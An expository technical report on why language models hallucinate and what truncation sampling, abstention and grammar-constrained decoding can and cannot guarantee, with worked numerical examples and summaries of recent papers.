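# Formal limits on hallucination-free generation in language models

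## How language models produce text, and which outputs count as errors

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it builds an answer a few characters at a time, basing each piece on a calculation of what tends to come next in that kind of writing. Many of the answers are right, but some are fluent, specific and false. These are usually called hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions an example in which lawyers paid a $5,000 fine for submitting legal research that cited non-existent cases.

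Two bodies of work address whether a system could avoid such errors altogether. Engineers have built text generation methods that are guaranteed to avoid particular mistakes, such as unbalanced brackets in computer code or the name of a court case that is missing from a database. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that certain kinds of systems must make some errors. These results are compatible because they concern different errors and place different conditions on the system. Understanding how they fit together requires knowing how a model produces text and distinguishing several ways an answer can be wrong.

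### From scores to text

Models work with tokens rather than words. A token is a short string of characters, such as a common word, part of a longer one, a punctuation mark, or a digit or two. A model's vocabulary, the list of all its tokens, is fixed and typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Tokenisers, which split text into tokens, can do so in ways that look arbitrary. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) tested the tokenisers of several models on the date "10271606" (27 October 1606). The Llama 3 and GPT-4o tokenisers split it into "102", "716" and "06", while those of the Qwen and Gemma models split dates into single digits.

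At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy vocabulary of four actions available to a customer-service program. The scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 have exponentials of about 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 19.125, so the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Because exponentials are always positive, even the action with the negative score has a nonzero probability.

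The program then picks one token, adds it to the text and computes a fresh set of scores for the next. The rule for picking is the decoding scheme. Whatever the rule, the probability that the model assigns to a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token, and the vertical bar means "given the tokens so far", including those of the question.

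The simplest decoding scheme is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. It involves no chance, so the same prompt under the same conditions gives the same answer. But as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, it may not find the most probable answer, because the most probable first token can begin a less probable answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is completing a date with one token for the day and one for the month. The most probable day is "15", with a probability of 0.30, and "01" has a probability of 0.20. After "15", the months are about equally probable, and the highest has a probability of 0.10. After "01", the month "01" has a probability of 0.50. Greedy decoding picks "15" and produces a date with a probability of 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, although "01-01" has a probability of 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10.

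Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Each draw depends on the earlier ones, so a complete answer appears with the probability given by the product formula, and "01-01" would appear in about one run in ten. Conversational systems in 2026 generally sample, according to Aboulalaâ, usually after trimming the probabilities, and several leading models no longer let users change the sampling settings.

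The support of a probability distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a plain model's support includes every string its vocabulary can form, true or false. A decoding scheme can shrink the support. Greedy decoding, for example, leaves one answer per prompt, which may be false. Kalai and Vempala observe that a model with full support will hallucinate with some positive probability, but add that this hardly matters if the probability is small. Theorists have therefore measured error in two ways. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines the error rate as the total probability of all erroneous outputs. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses the support instead. Under its basic definition, a generator fails if it could ever produce a wrong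 string or repeat one from its training data. A model whose false outputs had a combined probability of one in a billion would have a very low error rate but would still fail under the second definition.

Nothing in this process refers to truth. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to make the text of a large corpus as probable as possible. Aboulalaâ therefore interprets high probability as a sign that text is typical, not that it is correct. The training penalty grows without limit as the probability of a string in the corpus approaches zero, but probability given to a string outside the corpus matters only because it leaves less for other strings. The fitted model therefore spreads some probability well beyond the corpus, which lets it write new sentences, including false ones. Later training on human feedback shifts the distribution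 towards answers that people prefer. The standard formula for this step multiplies each answer's probability by a positive factor, so a disliked answer becomes rarer but keeps a nonzero probability.

### A birthday in the form DD-MM

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to answer only if it knew the date, and to use the format DD-MM. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

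A hypothetical retired schoolteacher appears in very few documents and has a birthday on 23 October. Someone asks a model for the date in the same form. The replies below differ in whether they follow the format and whether they are true.

| Reply | A calendar date in DD-MM form? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "31-02" | No | No |
| "15-06" | Yes | No |
| "23-10" | Yes | Yes |
| "In the autumn" | No | Yes |
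| "I don't know" | No | Makes no claim about the date |

An output is admissible if it satisfies a stated rule. In this example, the reply must be a calendar date written as DD-MM, but the rule could also be the grammar of a programming language or a list of existing court cases. Anyone who knows the rule can check whether an output is admissible without knowing anything about the schoolteacher.

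That makes the rule easy to enforce. At each step, a program can apply a mask, which sets to zero the probability of any token that cannot lead to an admissible output. If every token is a single character, then after "31-0" the mask leaves only 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8, since the other months that begin with a zero have no thirty-first day. "31-02" is no longer in the support, so it cannot appear. Of the 10,000 strings made of two digits, a hyphen and two digits, 366 are calendar dates, so the mask removes 9,634 wrong strings and leaves 365 wrong dates. (Kalai and colleagues count 364, ignoring 29 February.) *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language companion to that paper, puts the chance that a blind guess is correct at 1 in 365. A model with no information about the schoolteacher would always give a correctly formatted answer, but it would be wrong more than 99% of the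 time.

The mask also does some harm by blocking "In the autumn", which is true, and "I don't know", which would have been the honest reply. The model can decline to answer only if the rule includes that option.

Commercial systems offer guarantees of this type. In its developer documentation, *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI promises that responses will follow a format the programmer supplies, so the programmer need not worry about the model "hallucinating an invalid enum value". An enum is a fixed list of permitted entries, and "hallucinating" here means producing an entry that is not on the list. The promise doesn't cover an entry that is on the list but wrong for the case.

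When a model is supposed to work from a document, it can also err by saying something the document doesn't support. Suppose the request comes with a page of school history that describes the teacher's career but never gives a birthday. The reply "23-10" is still true, but nothing on the page supports it. Researchers on automatic summarisation treat this as an error in its own right. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) classes a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document. Such additions can be accurate, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes. An answer can even be true and contradict its source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a text that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that answers 1998, the correct year.

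The two standards are commonly called faithfulness (agreement with the source) and factuality (agreement with the world). *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts this distinction and warns that the criteria vary by task. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given or add invented details to it. A program that can compare the answer with the document can reject answers that do either, but there may be no such document for checking factuality.

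This report uses "hallucination" to mean a false or unsupported statement given as fact. Several authors define it more narrowly. Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods, and Kalavasis and colleagues exclude false statements that a model learned from errors in its training data.

The word "valid" has two technical senses in this literature. For Kalai and colleagues, the valid replies to a question about an arbitrary fact are the correct answer and an abstention. If a teacher's birthday is 23 October, "23-10" and "I don't know" are both valid, and "15-06" is an error. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), a valid string is a member of a target language, which is an infinite set of strings. The string "The teacher's birthday is 15 June" is valid if that set is all grammatical sentences, but invalid if it is all true sentences. The mathematics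 is the same in both cases, so a theorem about valid strings applies to truth only when the target language consists of true statements.

### Abstention and coverage

An abstention is an explicit refusal to answer. It makes no claim about the schoolteacher, so it cannot be false, but the person who asked does not get a date. Each abstention reduces the system's coverage, which is the share or set of questions to which it gives a definite answer.

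Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, defines hallucination exactly for yes-or-no questions about whether an item belongs to a fixed set A. The system must reply Yes, No or Abstain. It hallucinates if it replies No for an item in A or Yes for an item outside A. The system is sound if it never hallucinates, and it covers a set of questions D if it replies Yes or No to every question in D. A sound system that covers D therefore answers every question in D correctly.

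The birthday question fits this scheme if it is split into 366 questions of the form "Is it 23 October?" A system with only the information that the birthday falls in autumn can soundly answer No for every date in spring, but must abstain on the autumn dates. Coverage can therefore be partial, and it grows as the system gets more information, though for some questions it cannot grow far. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) cites unlisted birthdays as an example of real questions that will remain unanswerable however good search becomes.

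A model's coverage, the share of questions it answers, can rise a lot with almost no rise in correct answers. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Its older model o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The older model's coverage was thus 51 percentage points higher, with 2 points more correct answers and 49 points more errors.

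### Systems that never make an error

It is easy to build a system that never makes errors. A system that replies "I don't know" to everything never makes a false statement. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a variant that can only output "I am a language model". A system could also copy texts at random from a corpus that contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that both the constant abstainer and the copier fail at the basic task of pretraining, which is to approximate the distribution of text. The abstainer has no coverage of that distribution. The copier works only if someone has removed the errors from its corpus, and it can never write a new sentence. Because it picks texts at random, its reply to a question may be true but unrelated.

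The same paper describes a more useful design, a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for anything it cannot look up or compute. If the database entries are correct, the system does not hallucinate. It can even answer the question about the schoolteacher's birthday if someone has entered the date. Because such a system is possible, OpenAI denies that hallucination is inevitable. So do Kalai and Vempala, although they proved one of the best-known lower bounds on its rate.

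So nobody can prove that every system must err. A proof must add a requirement that the trivial systems fail to meet, and the theorems differ mainly in which requirement they add. One is coverage. If a computer program must give a definite answer to every question in a sufficiently rich formal domain, classical results on undecidable problems imply that some answers are wrong. Imamura works out how much of this difficulty remains when the program may abstain. Another requirement is calibration, which means roughly that the probabilities a model gives to statements match how often such statements occur in real text. Kalai and Vempala show that a calibrated model must hallucinate certain facts at about the rate at which such facts occur just once in its training data.

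Kleinberg and Mullainathan require novelty, meaning that the generator must produce strings that have not yet appeared among the examples. This rules out a generator that only copies its examples, but they prove that an algorithm can meet the requirement and, after some finite number of examples, make no more errors. Kalavasis and colleagues add breadth, which requires that the set of strings the generator can produce eventually include every unseen string of the target language. They prove that, for most collections of candidate languages, no generator in a large class that includes those working token by token can achieve both breadth and freedom from error.

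## Truncation sampling and tokens the true distribution never produces

Because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, sampling without truncation will eventually produce a token that no writer would have put there. Each such token is improbable, but there are tens of thousands of them. If their combined probability were 1% at every step, a 500-token text would have a more than 99% chance of containing at least one.

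Truncation sampling sets the probabilities of the least probable tokens to zero before each draw, then rescales the rest to sum to 1. This shrinks the support, as the date mask does in the birthday example. Truncation chooses which tokens to remove using only the model's probabilities, whereas a mask that enforces a grammar needs a rule about the output.

The usual truncation samplers differ in where they cut off low-probability tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) lists the probabilities that OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 gives to tokens after the words "My name", including 0.96 for "is", 0.032 for "'s", 0.0012 for "was" and 0.0004 for "and".

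| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Example after "My name" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most probable | k = 3 keeps "is", "'s" and "was" |
| Top-p (nucleus sampling) | The most probable, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least p | p = 0.95 keeps only "is" |
| Epsilon sampling | All with a probability above a fixed number ε | ε = 0.0003 keeps at least seven tokens, including "and" |
| Min-p | All with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability | A fraction of 0.05 puts the cut-off at 0.048 and keeps only "is" |

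All four rules amount to dropping tokens below a probability threshold. Epsilon sampling fixes the threshold in advance, while in the other rules it varies from step to step. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2025) designed min-p so that the threshold rises and falls with the probability of the most likely token.

### Truncation as the removal of smoothing

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, by Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), offers an explanation of why the cut helps. Because the training penalty for an unexpected token can be huge, training leads a model to give every token a little probability. The paper treats the model's distribution as a mixture:

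model = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × smoothing distribution

The true distribution describes what writers would put next. The true support is the set of tokens with a nonzero probability under this distribution. After "I went to the", for instance, "ate" has a true probability of zero. The smoothing distribution is close to uniform, and λ is close to 1, for example at least 0.8.

Under these assumptions, a token outside the true support gets only its share of the smoothing. If λ is 0.8, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the smoothing is uniform, that share is 0.2 / 50,000 = 0.000004. Any token with a higher probability must belong to the true support. Truncation is then an attempt to recover the true support by undoing the smoothing.

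Hewitt and colleagues also show why one bad token can ruin what follows. They smoothed a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text, by mixing in a uniform distribution. Once the model picks a word that the counts don't support, the last four words form a sequence it has never seen. It then has only the uniform distribution to choose from, and the text turns into a list of random words.

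### The threshold theorem

Finlayson and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't require the smoothing to be even. Let pᵢ be the true probability of token i in some context and qᵢ the model's probability. The theorem assumes a limit d on how far the model underestimates any log-probability:

log pᵢ − log qᵢ ≤ d for every token i with pᵢ > 0

This is the same as qᵢ ≥ e⁻ᵈ pᵢ, which also holds when pᵢ is zero. The model therefore gives every token at least e⁻ᵈ times its true probability, so a threshold of at least 1 − e⁻ᵈ discards every token outside the true support.

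The proof uses the fact that both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Any excess that the model gives to token i must come from the other tokens:

qᵢ − pᵢ = Σₖ≠ᵢ (pₖ − qₖ)

By the assumption, each term in the sum is at most (1 − e⁻ᵈ) pₖ. The true probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − pᵢ, so

qᵢ − pᵢ ≤ (1 − e⁻ᵈ)(1 − pᵢ) ≤ 1 − e⁻ᵈ

If token i is outside the support of the true distribution, pᵢ is zero and qᵢ is at most 1 − e⁻ᵈ, so a sampler that keeps only tokens with probabilities above that bound discards it.

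Without further assumptions, nobody can lower this threshold. Suppose writers choose equally among ten tokens, so each has a true probability of 0.1. A model gives each of them 0.05 and puts the remaining 0.5 on an eleventh token that no writer would use. The model has halved every true probability, so e⁻ᵈ is 0.5 and the required threshold is 0.5. Any lower threshold would let the eleventh token through.

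The low threshold in this example depends on the assumption of even smoothing. A mixture with λ = 0.8 gives every token at least 80% of its true probability, so without that assumption the theorem requires a threshold of 0.2. That is 50,000 times the 0.000004 calculated above, because the theorem covers the case where all the misplaced probability is on one token.

### The softmax bottleneck and the basis-aware test

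A threshold also cannot remove a bad token and keep a good one if the model gives the bad token more probability. Finlayson and colleagues' method can do this when the error comes from a particular feature of the model's design.

The model computes its scores by multiplying a list of numbers, called the hidden state, by a fixed table called the softmax matrix. In the largest GPT-2 model, the hidden state has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the scores cannot all vary independently. A matrix of the model's log-probabilities for many contexts has a rank (the number of independent columns) of at most 1,601, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. The corresponding matrix for real text may have a much higher rank, in which case the model must get some probabilities wrong.

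The bottleneck leaves traces that a sampler can use. Suppose that training has found the hidden state that minimises the expected penalty in a given context. Small changes to the hidden state then bring no improvement, so the derivative of the penalty is zero. Working out that derivative gives

Wᵀp = Wᵀq

where W is the softmax matrix, p the true distribution and q the model's. Each column of W assigns a number to every token, and the equation says that the average of those numbers is the same under both distributions. The basis-aware test searches for a distribution that satisfies the equation and gives token i zero probability. If there isn't one, token i must be in the true support.

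The paper combines this test with the assumption behind the threshold, that each true probability is at most eᵈ times the model's. Its toy example has three tokens, a hidden state that is the single number 2.55, and a softmax matrix with entries 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. The model's probabilities are about 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. With eᵈ = 1.9, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.9 = 0.474, so only token 2 passes.

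The combined test caps the true probabilities at about 0.63, 0.95 and 0.32. It also requires the matrix entries to average about 0.585, as they do under the model's distribution.

- **Token 1:** The distribution (0, 0.70, 0.30) has the right average and respects the caps. Token 1 might therefore have a true probability of zero, and the sampler rejects it.
- **Token 2:** Without this token, the average cannot exceed 0.55. No distribution qualifies, so the sampler keeps it.
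- **Token 3:** Without this token, only (0.78, 0.22, 0) has the right average, and 0.78 breaks the cap of 0.63. No distribution qualifies, so the sampler keeps it.

The sampler thus keeps tokens 2 and 3 and rejects token 1, although the model gives token 1 almost twice the probability of token 3. Token 1 may still be a good continuation, but the sampler rejects it because its test cannot confirm that.

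Later work suggests that the bottleneck plays a smaller role in the errors of real models. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that a model with the bottleneck can still identify the most probable token and its probability to any precision, so in theory the bottleneck does not affect greedy decoding. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) fitted about 84,000 next-token distributions from a training corpus under the same rank limit as a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The fit was far closer than that of any trained model in the study. The sample is tiny compared with the 300 billion predictions a model makes in training, but the result suggests that real models do not reach the minimum that the basis-aware test assumes.

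### How accurate the model must be

The usefulness of the threshold theorem depends on its assumption about how far the model can underestimate a token's true probability. At a threshold of 0.0003, a typical setting for epsilon sampling, the guarantee holds if 1 − e⁻ᵈ is at most 0.0003, which means the model must never give a token less than 99.97% of its true probability. If the model can give a token as little as 90% of its true probability, the threshold must be at least 0.1, and if it can give as little as half, the threshold must be at least 0.5.

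At most one token can have a probability above 0.5, so the last of these settings keeps either the most probable token, which amounts to greedy decoding, or no token. When no token passes, programs usually fall back on the most probable one, with no guarantee that the true distribution ever produces it. In the example with ten good tokens, the fallback would choose the eleventh token.

Some finite d always exists, because softmax never gives a token zero probability. But in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the smallest probability is at most 1/50,000, and the limit based on this fact alone gives a threshold of at least 0.99998. A useful threshold requires knowledge of the true distribution, which nobody has. Finlayson and colleagues concede that what "true" means for natural language is unclear, and suggest the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in.

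Izzo's measurements give an idea of the gap. He compared the predictions of Pythia models, an open family with public training data, with next-token frequencies in that data. He used total variation distance, which is the total amount by which a model underestimates token probabilities. Under the theorem's assumption, a model underestimates each token's probability by at most a fraction 1 − e⁻ᵈ, so the distance is also at most 1 − e⁻ᵈ. A guaranteed threshold therefore has to be at least as large as the distance.

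For the best-fitting 20% of the contexts in his sample, the distance was at most 0.0056. It was larger in the other 80%, so if the training frequencies stand in for the truth, a threshold of 0.0003 is at least 18 times too low there. Some of those large distances reflect poor estimates of the truth, since many of the contexts occur only once or twice in the data, but others do not. For example, one fragment of Java code that ends just before a programmer names a variable occurs 14,151 times, and the largest model's distance there was 0.79. The model spreads its probability over so many names that no token would pass a threshold of 0.79.

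The theorem explains how a threshold can work, but it does not guarantee that the settings used in practice work. People choose those settings based on the quality of the resulting text, as Finlayson and colleagues did in their experiments.

### Whole strings and true statements

Where the assumption holds, the guarantee extends from single tokens to whole strings. By the product formula, a string has positive true probability if each of its tokens has positive true probability given the tokens before it. Errors therefore do not build up with length, although the limit d must hold in every context that the program reaches.

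Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, represent the possible outputs as a tree in which truncation prunes branches at every step. If every remaining branch stays within the support of the true distribution, every complete path is a string that people could have written.

Truncation also removes good text. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often it would have excluded the next token of a human-written text. On average across five open models, top-k with k = 10 excluded about 18% of these tokens, top-p at 0.9 about 8%, and epsilon sampling at 0.0003 about 4%. In a separate test on GPT-2 models with k = 10, the rate was 42% for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12% for function words, such as "the" and "of".

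Even a perfect version of the guarantee would not ensure true output, because people write falsehoods. The true distribution in these theorems is over text, so its support includes every mistake a writer might make. Finlayson and colleagues gave GPT-2 a list of capital cities that ended "The capital of Ghana is". The model assigned 99% probability to "Acc", the start of "Accra", and 0.07% to "Kum", presumably the start of "Kumasi", another Ghanaian city. The basis-aware sampler accepted both. "Kum" may well belong to the true support, since someone has surely made that mistake, but it leads to a false answer.

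The same problem arises with the schoolteacher's birthday. Suppose a model treats each date as a single token and, because it has no information about her, gives each of 365 dates a probability of about 0.0027. Epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.0003 keeps every date, since each is nine times as probable as the threshold. Top-k with k = 10 would keep ten dates, most likely all wrong. Truncation can also remove the right answer. If a model gives 0.96 to a false date and 0.03 to the true one, top-p at 0.95 produces the false date every time. Truncation also changes the probabilities of the answers that remain, which matters for the theorems on calibration.

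Greedy decoding, the most severe form of truncation, does not solve the problem either. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models at several temperatures. Temperature divides the scores before softmax, so higher values flatten the probabilities. By convention, a temperature of zero means greedy decoding. Greedy decoding gave the best overall accuracy in only 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. For a given model, the best and worst temperatures rarely differed by more than 3 percentage points, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70.

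### How the samplers compare

Finlayson and colleagues first tested the basis-aware sampler on GPT-2, which was already dated in 2023. They had the model continue 5,000 passages of web text and scored the results with MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing. Their baseline was eta sampling, a variant of epsilon sampling whose threshold falls when the model is uncertain. No method scored best at every setting. With severe truncation, the basis-aware sampler scored higher at all four model sizes, for example 89.6 to 87.1 on the largest. Human judges preferred it by 43% to 38% in one comparison and by 48% to 47% in another. The sampler's full test took over a minute per token, but an approximation cut the average to about a tenth of a second. Neither MAUVE nor the judges' preferences measured whether the text was true.

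The advantages of newer samplers have been hard to confirm. Nguyen and colleagues presented min-p as a better balance of quality and variety, but *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence and found that the advantage disappeared once every sampler was tuned over the same number of settings. The analysis took about 6,000 hours of computation on high-end chips.

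Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, explain why such comparisons are hard to settle. Nearly all truncation samplers rank tokens by probability and keep everything down to some cut-off. At any given step, one of any two such samplers therefore keeps every token the other keeps, and possibly more. If the wider one excludes every token outside the true support, the narrower one does too. The basis-aware sampler is an exception because it can skip a token and keep a less probable one.

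If the narrower of two nested rules keeps tokens with a total probability of A and the wider one keeps B, the total variation distance between their distributions at that step is 1 − A/B. One can run both samplers together by drawing each token from the wider rule and using it for both whenever the narrower rule also allows it. The two texts then stay identical until a draw produces a token that only the wider rule allows. The samplers' accuracies, or their averages on any other score from 0 to 1, therefore differ by at most the probability that this ever happens.

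Even if A/B is 0.999 at every step, the two texts will diverge within 1,024 tokens about 64% of the time. Across all the settings Khanbayov and Kurban tried on six models, the limit was never below 0.998, which rules out almost nothing. Yet the difference in accuracy was at most 2.4% of the limit in the eight pairs of samplers where they measured it. So two samplers can almost always produce different texts and still be right about equally often. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that detecting a difference of one percentage point between min-p and top-p at common settings would take 8 to 32 answers per question on three standard benchmarks, and about 210 on a smaller set of competition problems.

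The benefit of truncation depends on temperature. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. Without truncation, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. More of their outputs ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, and most of those that La Rosa had another model inspect had degenerated into incoherent text. The share of complete but wrong answers did not rise. At 1.3, every truncation sampler he tried on these models recovered some of the lost accuracy.

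Default temperatures are typically between 0.6 and 1.0. La Rosa found that at 0.7 and 1.0, none of the samplers reliably improved on plain sampling for the six stable models he tested. The largest observed gain was 3.3 points, but with only 50 questions per task he could not rule out a gain of up to 9 points. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that keeps the same tokens at every temperature, but La Rosa reports that its advantage on school mathematics problems appears only above a temperature of 2.

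## Grammar-constrained decoding and outputs that break formal rules

Unlike truncation, constrained decoding checks tokens against a formal rule, such as the date format in the birthday example or the grammar of a programming language. It can exclude every output that breaks the rule, however inaccurate the model is. But it also changes the probabilities of the outputs that remain, and sometimes makes false ones more likely.

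### The masking algorithm

The rule defines a set L of admissible outputs. A prefix is completable if some continuation, possibly an empty one, turns it into a member of L. For calendar dates, "31-0" is completable and "31-02" is not. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, describe a procedure that amounts to the following steps:

1. Start with an empty output, or with any other completable prefix.
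2. Have the model compute the probabilities of the next token.
3. Set to zero the probability of every token that would make the prefix impossible to complete. Allow the end-of-text token only if the output already belongs to L.
4. Rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and draw a token.
5. Stop if it is the end-of-text token. Otherwise add it to the output and return to step 2.

The guarantee follows by induction, since the prefix is completable at the start and every step keeps it completable. If the vocabulary includes every single character, at least one token is always allowed, so the program never gets stuck, and it can stop only on a member of L. However, the model can keep writing inside an open bracket instead of closing it, so an output cut off by a length or time limit may still break the rule.

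Testing the whole vocabulary at every step is slow when the test is complicated. Mündler and colleagues draw a token, test it, and redraw only if it fails, which produces the same distribution. With a small model, Gemma 2 2B, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. When they tested the whole vocabulary instead, every benchmark problem exceeded a five-minute limit.

### Soundness and completeness

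Step 3 needs a procedure that decides whether a prefix is completable. In *ChopChop*, Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this procedure a monitor. A monitor is sound if every prefix it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts every completable prefix.

An unsound monitor leads the model into dead ends, where the program has to backtrack or stop. The program can still reject bad outputs by testing the finished text. An incomplete monitor blocks some admissible outputs, possibly including the true answer. For the calendar rule, a monitor that accepted only spring dates would be sound, but it would block the schoolteacher's real birthday, 23 October.

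Nagy and colleagues prove that, under top-k or top-p sampling, masking with a complete monitor never lowers the probability of an admissible output.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

For simple patterns such as dates, a monitor only needs to track which of a finite number of states the text is in. Nested structures, such as brackets within brackets, require a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building phrases out of smaller phrases. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) notes that a program can compute the allowed tokens for any such grammar in polynomial time. For deterministic grammars, the time is linear in the length of the output.

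One general method treats all possible completions of a partial text as a language. A program combines this language with the original grammar into a new grammar that generates exactly the completions the original grammar allows. The partial text can be validly completed if the new grammar generates at least one string, which is easy to test. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) applies this method to models that fill in text in any order, where the gaps may be in the middle. The method raised the share of programs that worked as intended by up to 7% and, on average, less than doubled the running time.

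Type systems impose rules beyond those of context-free grammars, such as that a function expecting a string must not receive a number. Mündler, He and colleagues give the example of a TypeScript program that breaks off after "parseInt(num", where "num" is a number and "parseInt" needs a string. A compiler would report an error if the argument ended there, but a monitor that checks code during generation must allow for a continuation such as ".toString()", which would fix the error. Their monitor searches a graph in which the nodes are types and the edges are operations that turn one type into another. Without the monitor, CodeLlama 34B continued with ", 10)" and the program did not compile, whereas with the monitor it continued with ".toString()".

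Mündler and colleagues cut the search short to make sure that it ends, so their monitor rejects some well-typed programs. It is sound but incomplete. The TypeScript monitor in *ChopChop* is complete but unsound, and no monitor for that task can be both sound and complete.

Rules about what a program computes can be even harder to enforce. Nagy and colleagues give the example of writing a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. After "1+2", the monitor must forbid "+", since that would leave the even number 2 in the sum, but it must allow another "2", since the text could become "1+221". Their monitor handles this case exactly. In general, though, whether a prefix has an admissible completion is undecidable, even when each finished program is easy to test. Programmers therefore have to write approximate tests or restrict the language.

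Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, generate video game scripts in a simplified, strongly typed version of the programming language Lua. By further restricting the language and carefully designing the set of game functions, they can guarantee that every script terminates and runs without errors. However, a script could still do the wrong thing, such as giving a monster the wrong powers.

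### How masking distorts probabilities

Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is *a* with probability 0.9 or *b* with probability 0.1, and the rule requires the second to be *c*. The model gives *c* a probability of 0.01 after *a* and 1 after *b*. The output "ac" is false and "bc" is true.

| Method | Inadmissible | False ("ac") | True ("bc") |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 89.1% | 0.9% | 10% |
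| Masking | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Rejection sampling | 0% | 8.3% | 91.7% |

The mask must allow *a*, because "ac" is admissible. The model therefore still starts with *a* nine times out of ten, and the mask then allows only *c*. This turns every inadmissible output into a false one, which can be worse, because a program can detect an inadmissible output and try again, but "ac" passes every formal test.

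Rejection sampling generates complete outputs without a mask and discards those that break the rule, so it samples from the whole model's distribution conditioned on the rule. "ac" and "bc" keep their original proportions of 0.9 to 10, so the false output, "ac", makes up 0.9/10.9, or 8.3%, of the accepted outputs.

The difference is easy to express in symbols. Let s be the current prefix, p(v | s) the model's probability for the next token v, and h(s) the probability that the model would end with an admissible output if it continued from s without a mask. For an allowed token, the two methods give

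masking: p(v | s) / Z(s)

conditioning: p(v | s) × h(sv) / h(s)

where Z(s) is the total probability of the allowed tokens and sv is the prefix with v added. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, derive the second formula from Bayes' rule. In the example, h is 0.01 after *a*, 1 after *b* and 0.109 at the start. Conditioning therefore cuts the probability of *a* from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109 = 0.083. Masking leaves it at 0.9. The two methods agree at a given step only if h is the same for every allowed token, as Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*.

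Masking divides the model's probability for a whole output by the product of the Z values from all its steps. It therefore favours outputs that pass through steps where the model put most of its probability on forbidden tokens. In this example, it multiplies the probability of "ac" by 100 and leaves that of "bc" unchanged.

In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and Li (2025) found the same pattern in a real model. They asked it for the function that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. The model assigned a probability of 57.44% to "matrix_rank", an old name that no longer works, 19.21% to the correct "linalg.matrix_rank", and 0.20% to "matrix_power", which exists but does something else. The mask had to allow the first token, "matrix", because several existing functions start with it. It then blocked "rank", and the probability of "matrix_power" rose to 57.70%.

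Conditioning restores the model's relative probabilities among admissible outputs, but these can also favor a false output. If "ac" were true and "bc" false, masking would give the true answer 90% of the time and rejection sampling only 8.3%.

### Why the exact correction is impractical

Computing h requires adding up the probabilities of all admissible continuations, while a monitor only has to check whether one exists. Nie and colleagues prove that computing this sum is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution.

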